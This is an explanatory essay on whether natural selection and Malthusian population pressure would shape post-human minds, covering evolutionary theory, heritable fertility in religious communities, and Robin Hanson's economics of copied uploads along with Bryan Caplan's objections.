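# Natural selection and deliberate design among post-human minds

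## What natural selection requires and what Malthus added

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more successors than others. Biologists use it to explain how living things got their present forms, and for nearly all of its history it has worked on bodies that took time to grow and were not designed by anyone. Philosophers and economists have asked whether it would also shape post-human minds, meaning any minds that succeed biological humans, whether software models of particular brains, heavily engineered human descendants, or artificial intelligences. Such minds might copy themselves in moments, rewrite their own make-up, or plan their reproduction centuries ahead. Some writers expect selection to act on them faster and more harshly than it ever acted on animals, while others expect them to escape it.

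Much of the disagreement depends on two older theories. One is the biologists' account of what a population must be like for natural selection to occur. The other is the account by the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834) of how population growth uses up growth in wealth.

### Three conditions, and no mention of genes

The most widely cited summary of Darwin's argument is the work of a geneticist. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three conditions, which in their usual modern wording run as follows:

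1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. Different reproductive success: some variants leave more offspring than others.

When all three conditions hold, the population will change, other things being equal. Lewontin's original wording was stricter, requiring that fitness itself pass from parent to offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that this requirement is too strong. In his example, height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to reproductive success from then on.

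The list doesn't mention genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just the same if offspring resembled their parents because of culture, and one of his examples involves no organisms. Spiegelman and colleagues had mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. Because the mutant's advantage depended on the substance, any statement about fitness has to specify an environment.

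The conditions also do not specify where the variation comes from. Godfrey-Smith notes that selection can work not only on random mutation but also on variation that tends in a useful direction, although it explains less of the result in the second case. He also sees no theoretical importance, within biology, in the distinction between natural selection and the artificial selection that breeders practise. So deliberate design does not by itself end selection among minds that design their successors. All three conditions still hold if the designs differ, each passes its features on, and some leave more successors than others.

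### The share rule

From here on, fitness means the expected number of successors that a variant leaves in a given environment. An organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has a fitness of five, whichever number it happens to leave. Drift is biologists' term for changes that come from luck alone.

Take two types, A and B, that copy themselves exactly. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a genetics textbook chapter, derives the rule for their shares in two steps. Each generation the number of As is multiplied by the fitness of A, and the number of Bs by the fitness of B. Divide one result by the other, and the size of the whole population drops out:

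new odds of A against B = old odds × (fitness of A ÷ fitness of B)

After t generations, the odds have been multiplied by that ratio raised to the power t. Suppose A begins as 1% of the population and leaves 1.1 successors for every one B leaves. The odds start at 1 to 99 and grow by a tenth each generation, so A becomes the majority in generation 49 and passes 99% in generation 97. Forty-nine generations take over 1,200 years for people, at 25 years per generation, and seven weeks for something that copies itself once a day.

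Only the ratio of the types' fitnesses affects how their shares of the population change. Fitnesses of 2.2 and 2.0 change the shares in exactly the same way as 0.55 and 0.5, though the population grows rapidly in the first case and dies out in the second.

The chapter also describes a real case, a macaque infected with an immunodeficiency virus. Twelve weeks after infection, researchers gave the animal an antiviral drug and the amount of virus in its blood began to fall, so the original strain's fitness had presumably dropped below one. A resistant mutant, undetectable in week 13, made up about 65% of the virus by week 16 and all of it by week 20. If the mutant began as a single copy among 150,000 at the start of treatment, and the virus went through one generation a day, the share rule implies that the mutant left nearly 1.6 times as many successors per generation as the original strain.

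Natural selection depends on how soon individuals reproduce as well as how many offspring they leave. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every individual splits into two, but type A does so sooner than type B. Type A takes over even though every individual leaves exactly two offspring. If A splits after one day and B after two, A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of about 1.41. So when lifetimes differ, one has to count successors over a fixed period, and a mind that copies itself early has an advantage over one that makes the same number of copies late.

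The share rule also assumes perfect copying, and real inheritance is noisier than that. Godfrey-Smith (2014), in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, uses an equation by George Price to show what noise can do. It splits the change in the average value of any trait into two parts:

change in average = effect of different reproductive success + average change between parent and offspring

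In a hypothetical population, two individuals are large, with size 2, and two are small, with size 1. The large pair leave three offspring and the small pair leave one, but one of the large pair's offspring is small. The new generation therefore also has two large members and two small ones. Selection raised the average size by 0.25 and inheritance lowered it by 0.25, so the average stayed the same. In animals, the inheritance effect is mostly a nuisance. In a population whose members redesign their own successors, it could become larger than the selection effect, and much of the hope that design might overrule selection is based on that possibility.

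### The Malthusian model

Malthus's argument concerns how many individuals there are and how well they live, and it has no need of types at all. A common modern version starts from income per head:

y = A(R/N)^a

Here y is income per head, A the level of technology, R the stock of a resource in fixed supply (historically, land), and N the population. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and the higher it is, the faster income falls as more people share the same resource. The model's only other assumption is that population grows while y is above a subsistence level and shrinks while y is below it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, based an account of world population since one million BC on this model.

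Suppose an invention doubles A, with a = 0.5. Everyone's income doubles at first, so the population grows. By the time the population has doubled, income has fallen to about 1.41 times its old level. That is still above subsistence, so the population keeps growing. It stops when it has quadrupled, because the square root of one quarter is one half, and halving the doubled income returns it to its old level. In general, the long-run population is R(A/s)^(1/a), where s is the subsistence income. Kremer thought one-third was a generous estimate of land's share of output. With a = 1/3, the same invention would multiply the population by eight, and income would again return to its old level.

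"Subsistence" is the income at which a population just replaces itself, which need not be the edge of starvation. In the model in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011), parents spend a constant fraction of their income on children, and income settles at the cost of raising a child divided by that fraction. If a child costs 10 units and each parent, raising children alone, spends a fifth of income on them, income settles at 50. If the cost of a child halves, income settles at 25. Cheaper reproduction therefore lowers equilibrium income, which is relevant when the offspring are copies of software.

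Ashraf and Galor tested whether the world ever behaved like this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. A large population may itself speed up invention, so they could not simply correlate technology with population. They used the date at which each region took up farming as a stand-in for its later technology, and traced that date to the wild plants and animals that happened to be available for domestication. Better technology and better land went with significantly denser populations in all three years. Their effects on income per head were not significantly different from zero, and the estimates were about ten times smaller than those for density. A modest effect on income could have gone undetected, especially with income figures that old, but the gap between the two sets of estimates is hard to explain without something like Malthus's mechanism.

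Malthus's model has not described the past two centuries, in which income per head rose about tenfold. Bostrom gives the usual explanation in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which is that economies grew faster than Malthus expected and populations grew more slowly, because fertility fell in rich countries. The model's assumption about behaviour failed, since higher income no longer led people to have more children. This does not refute its assumption that crowding lowers income per head, so the model could apply again to any population in which higher income led to more offspring.

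### Population pressure is one thing and selection another

In a recollection that PBS reproduces, Darwin described reading Malthus on population in October 1838 and seeing at once that, in a struggle for existence, favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to disappear. Perhaps because of that history, writers on the future often treat two claims as one, although either could be true without the other. The first is that population will grow until it presses on resources, and the second is that the types which spread fastest will prevail.

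Natural selection can occur without scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If they start in equal numbers, and one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, the faster strain will outnumber the slower by about a thousand to one after ten hours, even though no cell has run short of food.

Malthusian pressure can exist without selection. In Ashraf and Galor's model, every member of a generation is identical, so there is no variation to select from, yet the population still grows until income is back where it started. A society of exact copies of one mind, all keen to make more copies, could end up just as poor.

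Scarcity does change what happens to the losers. In the broth, the slower strain has multiplied about a millionfold during those ten hours, even though its share of the population has shrunk to a tenth of a per cent. In a vessel with room for only a limited number of cells, the faster strain takes the slower one's places until the slower one disappears. The difference between dilution and extinction matters a great deal to anyone who cares whether a particular way of life survives somewhere.

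Philosophers of biology disagree about how tight this connection is. Godfrey-Smith holds that scarcity ties relative success to absolute success. He contrasts it with the case of the rabbits that settlers took to Australia, among which the less fit multiplied for a time along with the fittest. Lewens, in *The Nature of Philosophy and the Philosophy of Nature*, objects that when resources are scarce enough, even the most successful type may be declining, only more slowly than the others. He is right about a collapsing population, but the Malthusian model ends with a population that has levelled off at a fixed size, where a larger share does mean larger numbers, as Godfrey-Smith holds. Lewens also argues, following Darwin, that when scarcity makes competition intense, very slight differences can decide who lives.

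### The minds in question and the two answers

An upload, or emulation, is a working software model of a particular human brain. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes one way to make an upload: freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, reconstruct the network of neurons and the strengths of their connections, and run the result on a powerful enough computer. An engineered mind is one whose designers chose some or all of its traits, by altering human biology or building an artificial intelligence from scratch. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own design, including its ability to make further improvements. No one has yet uploaded a human being, so arguments about uploads rest on theory and analogy.

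Natural selection might still shape a population of such minds, or something else might take over. On one view, selection would return with new force. A human child takes about fifteen years to mature, whereas a copied upload is an adult immediately, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double in days or less. Free copying would then drive incomes back down to subsistence and reward whatever traits spread fastest, whether or not anyone values them. Bostrom presents this prospect as a danger, while the economist Robin Hanson had explored it in the 1990s as a problem in economics.

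The opposite answer starts from the fact that selection has already produced brains, which work differently from selection itself. As Godfrey-Smith observes, a brain can reason and plan without trying out every idea in practice to see which survive. More capable minds might plan their own future in the same way. Each proposal for how they would do this interferes with a different part of natural selection. Very accurate copying would cut off the supply of new variation. Deliberate redesign would work through inheritance, the second term in Price's equation. Foresight might remove the differences in reproductive success, if minds that care about other things can see that they must also reproduce as successfully as their rivals. And a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could decide who reproduces and how much.

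All of these proposals have a coverage problem. A lineage, meaning an individual and its descendants or copies, can keep its own traits fixed or limit its own numbers, but that does not bind other lineages. If even one lineage in a million goes on copying freely and leaves 10% more successors per generation than the rest, then by the share rule it becomes the majority in 145 generations.

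## Selection for large families in present-day humans

Rich societies already contain lineages whose high birth rates could eventually offset everyone else's low ones. Women in most countries now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, which is roughly the number needed to replace a population with low child mortality. Some religious communities in the same countries average about six. If their children stay in the community and have equally large families, then by the share rule these communities will make up an ever larger part of the population. The low birth rates that have helped keep rich countries out of the Malthusian condition would then be temporary.

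### Low fertility as a disequilibrium

A population is in evolutionary equilibrium when no heritable variant could leave more successors than the common types do. Rich countries seem far from this equilibrium. Many couples could afford to raise more children than they have, and people who have more children tend to have more grandchildren. Some writers therefore call low fertility an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that living conditions changed within a few generations and selection has not yet adapted people to them. The economist Vogl, who studies how fertility runs in families, cites Theodore Bergstrom's 1995 warning of the "disquieting possibility" that the West's low birth rates are not a long-run equilibrium.

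According to Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, changes in the environment over the past 200 years lowered fertility and for a time made it more heritable. Someone with only a weak wish for children would once have had them anyway. With reliable contraception and other things to do, that person may now have none, while someone with a strong wish still has four. Differences in temperament that used to have little effect on family size now have a large one, so selection can act on them.

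Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, worked out where such a process would end. In their model, people inherit preferences, resources are limited, and population size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the highest fitness the resources allow, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People then act as if they were maximising the sum of well-being per head across all present and future generations, without discounting later ones. Selection works against impatience because a family that runs down its capital for its own enjoyment leaves less for its heirs to live on.

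Selection also favours different preferences in different environments. Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving* that Hansson and Stuart thought harsh winters selected for a taste for work and for building up capital, and that this might be why humans first escaped the Malthusian state in regions with such winters. But Collins points out that these regions are thinly populated, whereas high productivity in a Malthusian economy produces dense populations. The theory may therefore have to assume that preferences formed when the first settlers arrived and have hardly changed since.

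The model describes an end state without dating it, but Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, recommended it to readers who wondered whether their descendants would want the same things they did. Twelve years later, he described the present as an exception in an essay called "This is the Dream Time". He quotes the essay in a later blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime Drift*. Our distant ancestors lived near subsistence in a slowly changing world, and their behaviour was well adapted to it. Hanson expects our distant descendants to be similarly well adapted. Today's rich societies differ because their wealth lets people live long and happily while holding false beliefs and values that do not help them reproduce. He cited low fertility as an example, and noted that subgroups such as the Hutterites were already growing much faster than everyone else. Looking back, he thought he had paid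 too much attention to the delusions and too little to how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

### How strongly fertility runs in families

Selection can reverse the decline only if a tendency towards large families passes from parents to children. Genetic heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences. The classic way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary. If identical twins are more alike in how many children they have, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

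*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews estimates of how heritable fertility is. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 extra children for each extra child her mother had had, and 0.11 for each extra child her grandmother had had. He put heritability at about 0.4. A 1999 survey of research on low-fertility countries found an average of around 0.2. Among Danish twins born in the 1950s, genes accounted for slightly more than a quarter of the variation in fertility, and a study of Americans found a median heritability of 0.33. The environment that siblings share, which includes their parents' customs, generally mattered less than genes.

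Twin studies can overstate genetic effects if identical twins lead more similar lives than fraternal twins for non-genetic reasons. Another method avoids this problem by testing whether unrelated people who are genetically more alike also have more similar numbers of children. Its results also show a genetic influence.

The heritability of fertility can change over time, though. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, it was close to zero before fertility began to fall and reached as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the decline. This fits the idea that new conditions exposed existing genetic differences. The next change in conditions could therefore expose other differences or hide these.

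In a Danish sample, people with four or more siblings made up 8.8% of those born in 1968 and 1969, but had 15.1% of the children born to that cohort by the end of 1994. The cohort was about 26 by then, so some of the excess may come from having children earlier, which is itself a reproductive advantage.

### A projection that includes heredity

The United Nations method that Collins and Page started from assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-run average. They replaced this with a formula that animal breeders use:

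change in fertility per generation = heritability × (average size of the family a child grows up in − average number of children per woman)

The two averages differ because large families contain more children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average per woman is two. But three of the four children grow up in a family of three, so the average child's family has 2.5 children. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when births are independent random events. In that distribution the gap is always exactly one child, so with their heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per 30-year generation. A country at 1.6 children per woman would be back above replacement in two generations.

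The effect on long-range forecasts is large. The median projection for world fertility at the end of this century rose from 1.82 children per woman under the original method to 2.21, and the projection for Europe rose from 1.83 to 2.46. Projected world population in 2100 rose from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion, and the estimated chance of its levelling off this century fell below 5%.

Fertility has since fallen. According to Eurostat, women in the European Union had about 1.57 children each in 2016 and 1.38 in 2023, a fall of nearly 0.03 a year, while the formula implies a rise of 0.01 a year. Collins and Richards also suggested in 2012 that a recent upturn in developed countries was the beginning of a broad recovery, but no such recovery followed. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

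Selection could still be raising fertility. An increase of 0.01 a year is easy to miss when something else is lowering fertility three or four times as fast. Collins and Page said their projection assumed no new shocks and no new low-fertility ways of living, and gave automation and very attractive virtual reality as possible examples. They also described a model by Kolk and colleagues in which a low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly, then people who prefer large families in spite of it gradually become more common and fertility recovers. Fertility would not recover if new low-fertility lifestyles kept appearing fast enough.

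Collins and Page doubted that this could go on indefinitely. People in rich countries already control their fertility almost completely, few children die, and most women work, so any further decline would need a cause to which the growing part of the population is not yet resistant. The record since then suggests that such causes arise easily. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson set their result beside research that leaves out heredity and expects fertility to keep falling far below replacement. A commenter writing as one of the paper's authors replied that heredity acts against the decline, and that whether it would carry fertility back above replacement was a fair question that needed more research.

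### Communities that keep their children

Selection on small genetic differences is slow. Religious communities with very large families could change a population much faster if their children stay in the community, because these families have several more children than others and pass on their high fertility through upbringing.

The Hutterites are a Protestant group who hold property in common on farm colonies in Canada and the northern United States. They grew from 443 people in about 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, with married women having around ten children each. Their birth rate has since fallen steeply. The Amish, another Protestant group, who limit their use of modern technology, numbered about 178,000 in North America in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. They double about every 20 years, and roughly 85% of their children join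 the church as adults. If each woman has six children, three of them daughters, and 85% stay, each generation is 2.55 times as large as the last. With 28 years between generations, the population would grow 3.4% a year, which matches the actual Amish growth rate.

The Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews, are a much bigger community. The Israel Democracy Institute counted about 1.39 million of them in Israel in 2024, nearly 14% of the population, with between six and seven children per woman and growth of about 4% a year. They could hardly grow that fast if a large part of each generation left. If half left, the same birth rate would eventually produce growth of less than 2% a year.

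How fast a high-fertility group grows depends on how many of its children stay in it. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of a population and has six children per woman, while everyone else has 1.6. If all the group's children stay, the ratio of its members to everyone else multiplies by 6 ÷ 1.6, or 3.75, each generation. The group makes up 43% of the population after five generations and 74% after six.

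Now suppose that half of its children leave and have families of the size usual outside. The group still grows, by half in each generation, but it also keeps supplying people to the majority. Its share stops rising when the two effects balance:

long-run share = (retention × group fertility − majority fertility) ÷ (group fertility − majority fertility)

With half of the children staying, this is (3 − 1.6) ÷ (6 − 1.6), or about 32%. Other retention rates give very different futures:

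| Children who stay | Group's size, each generation | Long-run share | Total population in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 3.0 | 100% | grows |
| 85% | × 2.55 | 80% | grows |
| 50% | × 1.5 | 32% | grows |
| 30% | × 0.9 | 5% | shrinks |

A community's growth depends on its fertility multiplied by the share of children who stay. A group with three children per woman that keeps 95% of them will outgrow a group with six that keeps 45%. Selection among communities therefore favours whatever keeps people in, such as separate schools or a separate language, as much as it favours large families. In *Staying Like Foragers*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks present civilisation is likely to fall and give way to others, perhaps built by descendants of the Amish and the Haredim.

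### Inheritance without growth

The last row of the table illustrates the main objection to all forecasts of this kind. The group there has almost four times the fertility of its neighbours and passes it on to some of its children. Its share of the population rises, yet both the group and its neighbours shrink. Critics of the rebound forecasts have made the general point that, in the simplest case, where nobody joins from outside, a high-fertility group grows only if the average woman has more than one daughter who keeps to the group's ways.

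A population can shrink even if daughters switch between high and low fertility in both directions. Suppose high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. If 80% of the daughters of high-fertility women also have high fertility, and 25% of the daughters of low-fertility women switch to it, high-fertility women settle at about three-quarters of the population. Women from large families then tend to have large families, but the population still shrinks by a little over 1% per generation. A correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility, which is what most of the family studies measure, therefore doesn't show whether the population will grow.

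The critics also argue that a group with higher fertility than its neighbours can still fall below replacement. The Demographic and Health Surveys include data on women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly poorer countries, which together have 60% of the world's births. In all but two of those countries, women born later had fewer children by the age of 30. When researchers divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, they found that fertility was falling in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups from women born in the 1940s to those born in the 1970s. The proportion of Americans in the same survey who counted as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

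These averages describe ordinary religious Americans, so they are weak evidence about the groups that matter most, such as the Amish. A forecast of eventual growth needs only one community that maintains a high birth rate and retains its children as members. The Amish and Haredim have done both for several generations. The Hutterites have also remained separate, but they have begun to have smaller families.

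According to Vogl, the link between the family sizes of parents and their children first helped fertility fall and then began to hold it up. Before the decline, more skilled parents had larger families. When the decline began, their fertility dropped below that of others, which broke the link. As fertility nears replacement, the link grows stronger again, and people from large families contribute more to the next generation. The overall effect on birth rates has been small in the data so far.

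Galiani and Sosa's *Composition Beats Collapse* models parents who choose how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their own culture. In its results for the United States and the world, groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows. Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026) quotes the paper's further result that Muslims become the largest religious tradition within ten generations. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), an economics blog, urges caution about the paper and sees no prospect of fertility returning to replacement. Ten generations is about 300 years, and a simulation that long depends heavily on groups keeping their current habits, yet fertility in many Muslim countries has fallen very fast within the last two generations.

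### The time it would take

Even the rapid version is slow compared with technological change. In the example, if all the group's children stay, the group takes a little over five generations, or about 150 years, to reach half the population. The Amish are now slightly more than 0.1% of Americans, and at their present growth rate they would need about two centuries to match the current US population. If only half the children stay, the whole population in the example shrinks to a quarter of its original size over eight generations before the group's growth reverses the decline, and it takes some 450 years to recover.

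That leaves a long time for people to change how reproduction works. They might choose their children's traits, or create minds that multiply by copying. Either would make present differences in family size a poor guide to which lineages prevail.

If nothing of the sort happens, the outcome depends on whether any community can keep having large families and keep its children in the community. If none can, world population will keep falling, and selection among the remaining groups may only slow the fall. If one can, population will grow again, but not for long on a historical scale. A thousand years of growth at the Amish rate would put more than a million people on every square metre of land. Long before then, either the growing groups would all choose smaller families or their incomes would fall to subsistence.

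## How copying minds could bring back subsistence wages

Human lineages with large families need a century or more to outnumber their neighbours, because parents have to bear, raise and educate each new member. Copying an uploaded mind would skip these steps. Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that this would make Darwinian selection of human values a powerful force again, and that wages would fall to roughly the cost of running a mind.

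He assumed that people would learn to copy brains before they could write software as capable as a human. Uploads could then do skilled work that no program could do, so making them would be profitable. The rest of his argument is mostly ordinary labour economics.

### Copies bought on credit

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind either way whether the world contains more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would begin with all her skills and memories but none of her possessions, and it would have to earn its own living. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. She wouldn't need any savings, because a lender could pay for the copy's brain and body and collect repayments from its wages. She would therefore go on agreeing to copies as long as

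expected wage > lowest income she would accept for a copy + loan repayments

Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an uploaded lawyer would make a copy of herself if it kept $20,000 a year after repayments of $5,000. The first copy starts work at once and competes with other lawyers. As more copies follow, the wage drops to $60,000 and then $40,000, but copying remains worthwhile to her until the wage reaches $25,000. If another upload with the same skills would accept $10,000, copying continues until the wage is $15,000. By then there are far more lawyers than before, many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large part of the profession.

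The wage therefore depends on the least demanding upload who can do the job, and hardly at all on what the average upload would accept. Hanson thought a few willing uploads would be enough, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. One reader on Overcoming Bias argued that such a conspiracy would break down because any upload earning more than the cost of its computer time could lose its job to a similar one, perhaps its own copy, that asked for a cent less. A lineage might forbid its members to undercut one another, and Hanson expected some lineages to control their numbers in this way, but they could not control another lineage with similar skills.

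Uploads could also enter trades that none of them had practised. One upload would borrow the cost of learning the work, and its copies would share the debt. Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage in each type of job:

wage = cost of hardware + training cost ÷ number of trained copies + whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete

If the hardware for each copy costs $10,000 over a career and the training, done once, costs $200,000, ten copies would each have to earn $30,000 to cover both. With a million copies, each would have to earn $10,000.20. Long training helps keep the pay of surgeons and lawyers high today, but it would add almost nothing to the pay of an upload in a trade that employed many copies.

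Hanson expected wages to hold up longer in some trades than in others. Early uploads might have poor bodies, which would protect janitors for longer than programmers. A large family of copies might lack the variety of ideas that creative work requires, and most jobs take time to learn from colleagues. He thought wages would stop falling early if almost no capable upload considered copies worth making at such low pay. Otherwise, they would fall until living on any less would make uploads too unproductive to earn even that smaller amount.

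### How quickly incomes could fall

Income per head falls whenever the number of copies grows faster than output. Suppose uploads each start with 100 times the subsistence income, their number doubles every week, and output doubles every month. After four weeks, 16 times as many uploads share slightly less than twice the output, so each has about an eighth of the original income. They reach subsistence after about nine weeks, when the population has grown roughly 400-fold and output only fourfold.

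Even if incomes started at 10,000 times subsistence, they would fall to subsistence in about 17 weeks. Slower copying would lead to the same outcome. If the number of uploads doubled every six months and output doubled every 15 years, as it has in the industrial era, incomes would fall from 100 times subsistence to subsistence in about three and a half years. In a mailing-list post, *Re: overpopulation*, Hanson (1998) made the general point that once population can grow fast enough, the outcome hardly depends on how fast it grows.

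The two growth rates are linked, though, because every copy needs a computer and computers are part of output. Uploads could spread quickly through existing machines, but after that their number could grow only as fast as factories built new ones. The new workers would also raise output. Incomes might therefore take much longer than nine weeks to reach subsistence, but they would keep falling as long as it was profitable to build another computer and run another worker on it.

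Output might also keep ahead of copying for a time, as it has kept ahead of human births for two centuries, but it could not do so forever. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* explains why in discussing the limits to growth in computing power. Settlers in space cannot travel faster than light, so the resources within their reach grow at most with the cube of time, and physics limits how much information a given volume can hold. A quantity that grows with the cube of time doubles whenever the time elapsed increases by 26%. A thousand years after expansion began, the next doubling of resources would take 260 years, and after a million years it would take 260,000. Copying has no such slowdown, since each copy can make further copies at the same rate as the original. Even a population that doubled once a century would eventually outgrow the resources that expansion could supply.

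### Which values would spread

Few people today who would make productive uploads would be willing to work for bare subsistence. If values stayed the same, copying might stop while wages were still comfortable. But Hanson expected values to change. As wages fell, only capable uploads who valued life even when it was hard would agree to more copies, and those copies would share their attitude. Before long, the dominant values would be those of the few original uploads most willing to work for low wages.

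Hanson concluded that selection would favour whatever values gave a lineage the highest long-term financial return on everything it spent, including what it spent on skills and leisure. Hansson and Stuart had reached a similar result for human families. Selection would not favour a love of copying for its own sake, because copies cost money and the number of copies in a lineage depends in the long run on its wealth. Suppose one lineage spends freely on copies and soon has four times as many members as a thriftier rival. If its wealth and numbers then grow by 5% a year while the rival's grow by 10%, the rival overtakes it in about 30 years. Lineages that copy too little also lose, because they pass up copies that would have paid for themselves.

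Hanson therefore did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. They would keep any comfort or rest that raised their productivity enough to cover its cost, and lose what he called frills. A desire to raise children would be a handicap, since an adult copy could bring a fresh point of view at much lower cost than raising a child.

Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose a copy costs $10 to create and has a one in ten chance of earning $150. A lineage that makes 1,000 copies spends $10,000 and earns about $15,000, but around 900 of the copies run out of money and lose their brains and bodies. Many people would refuse to make copies on those terms. Others might regard the loss as no worse than forgetting a party where they had been drunk, since only the experience since the last copying disappears. Hanson expected selection to favour the second attitude.

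Selection would not favour recklessness. If a lineage repeatedly bets everything on an even chance of tripling its wealth, its expected wealth grows by half each round, but its chance of surviving ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. In a footnote, Hanson suggested that selection would produce minds that value the returns in each short period roughly logarithmically, which means that they count every doubling of wealth equally and would not risk total ruin for any prize.

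Lenders with foresight could speed up selection by refusing the first loan to unsuitable lineages, which would otherwise continue until they failed. Hanson thought investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because these people would be the most likely to repay. Someone might also run an upload repeatedly from the same starting point, with a different drug or other alteration each time, and copy the version that worked best. Hanson didn't recommend such experiments but thought someone would carry them out if they were effective.

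But lenders and natural selection would not favour exactly the same people. Lenders would prefer pliable borrowers who hand over nearly everything, but such a lineage would have little left to invest in copies of its own. The best investors among the uploads could keep enough of their returns to grow rich only if lenders had to compete for good borrowers.

### What *The Age of Em* changed

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expanded the argument into a detailed forecast of an economy of uploads, which Hanson now called ems. The book is more specific about how few scanned people it would take to bring wages down. Once 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, Hanson expected almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. He expected the 1,000 most productive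 lineages to earn most of the wages, and compared their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

Extra pay for talent would largely disappear, because the most talented upload would be as easy to copy as any other. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson adds that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than now, since lawyers would no longer cost more. Although each worker would earn little, he expected total wages to make up a larger share of world income than they do today.

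The book also describes what subsistence would be like. Uploads would work perhaps 12 hours a day by their own clocks, but they could live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, illness or dirt. Over a very wide range of speeds, the cost of running an upload would be proportional to its speed. An upload that could not find work might therefore live at a thousandth of its former speed for about a thousandth of the cost, an option that starving farmers did not have. Hanson expected most uploads to retire in this way after a few centuries of experience, because their minds would become too inflexible to compete with younger copies.

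In 1994 Hanson predicted a relaxed attitude to ending a copy, and this became central to his later forecast. Most work would go to what he calls spurs, copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by the end of it. They would cost a half or a third as much as ordinary workers, but whatever they learned on the job would be lost.

In the book's opening chapters, Hanson suggests that the economy might double every month or so and that the whole era might last only a year or two. That would feel like millennia to uploads running at about a thousand times human speed. He doubts that anyone could usefully redesign uploads' brains in that time beyond a limited set of adjustments. Much of the selection in the book is therefore among people who already exist. It can change who makes up the population very quickly, because employers can copy the best candidate as soon as they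 identify one. Once the best lineages fill the jobs, further change depends on new differences arising among the copies.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, accepted much of the wage argument. In the same post on Econlib, he called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but he thought it would finally apply once people could copy minds like software. In a longer critique on Econlib, he disputed Hanson's predictions about the speed of growth and the kind of people who would become uploads, as well as the idea that they would be free.

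Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled its present growth rate. Hanson based his estimate partly on special printers that could already make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, such a machine could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also argued that growth had jumped twice before, with farming and with industry, and that another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of weeks or months. Caplan replied that zoning rules, natural resources and any task that uploads did badly would get in the way, and that faster growth would run into more such obstacles. In their exchange on Econlib, Hanson answered that people could have used the same reasoning to rule out the earlier jumps.

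Two past jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, so Caplan has the stronger argument on this point. But slower growth would not keep wages above subsistence. If output did not grow at all in the earlier example, weekly copying would bring incomes down to subsistence in less than seven weeks instead of nine. If computers were the bottleneck, there would be fewer uploads, but they would bid against one another for the available machines and end up paying the owners whatever they earned above subsistence. Wages would stay above subsistence only if the copying of workers were limited more tightly than the supply of hardware.

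Caplan's second objection is that Hanson reasons about uploads by analogy with ordinary people, yet expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers would not pick humble workaholics with hardly any private life, who would serve them without complaint. In a reply that Hanson added to *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan wrote that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that there is no standard theory for answering that question. He thought at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves.

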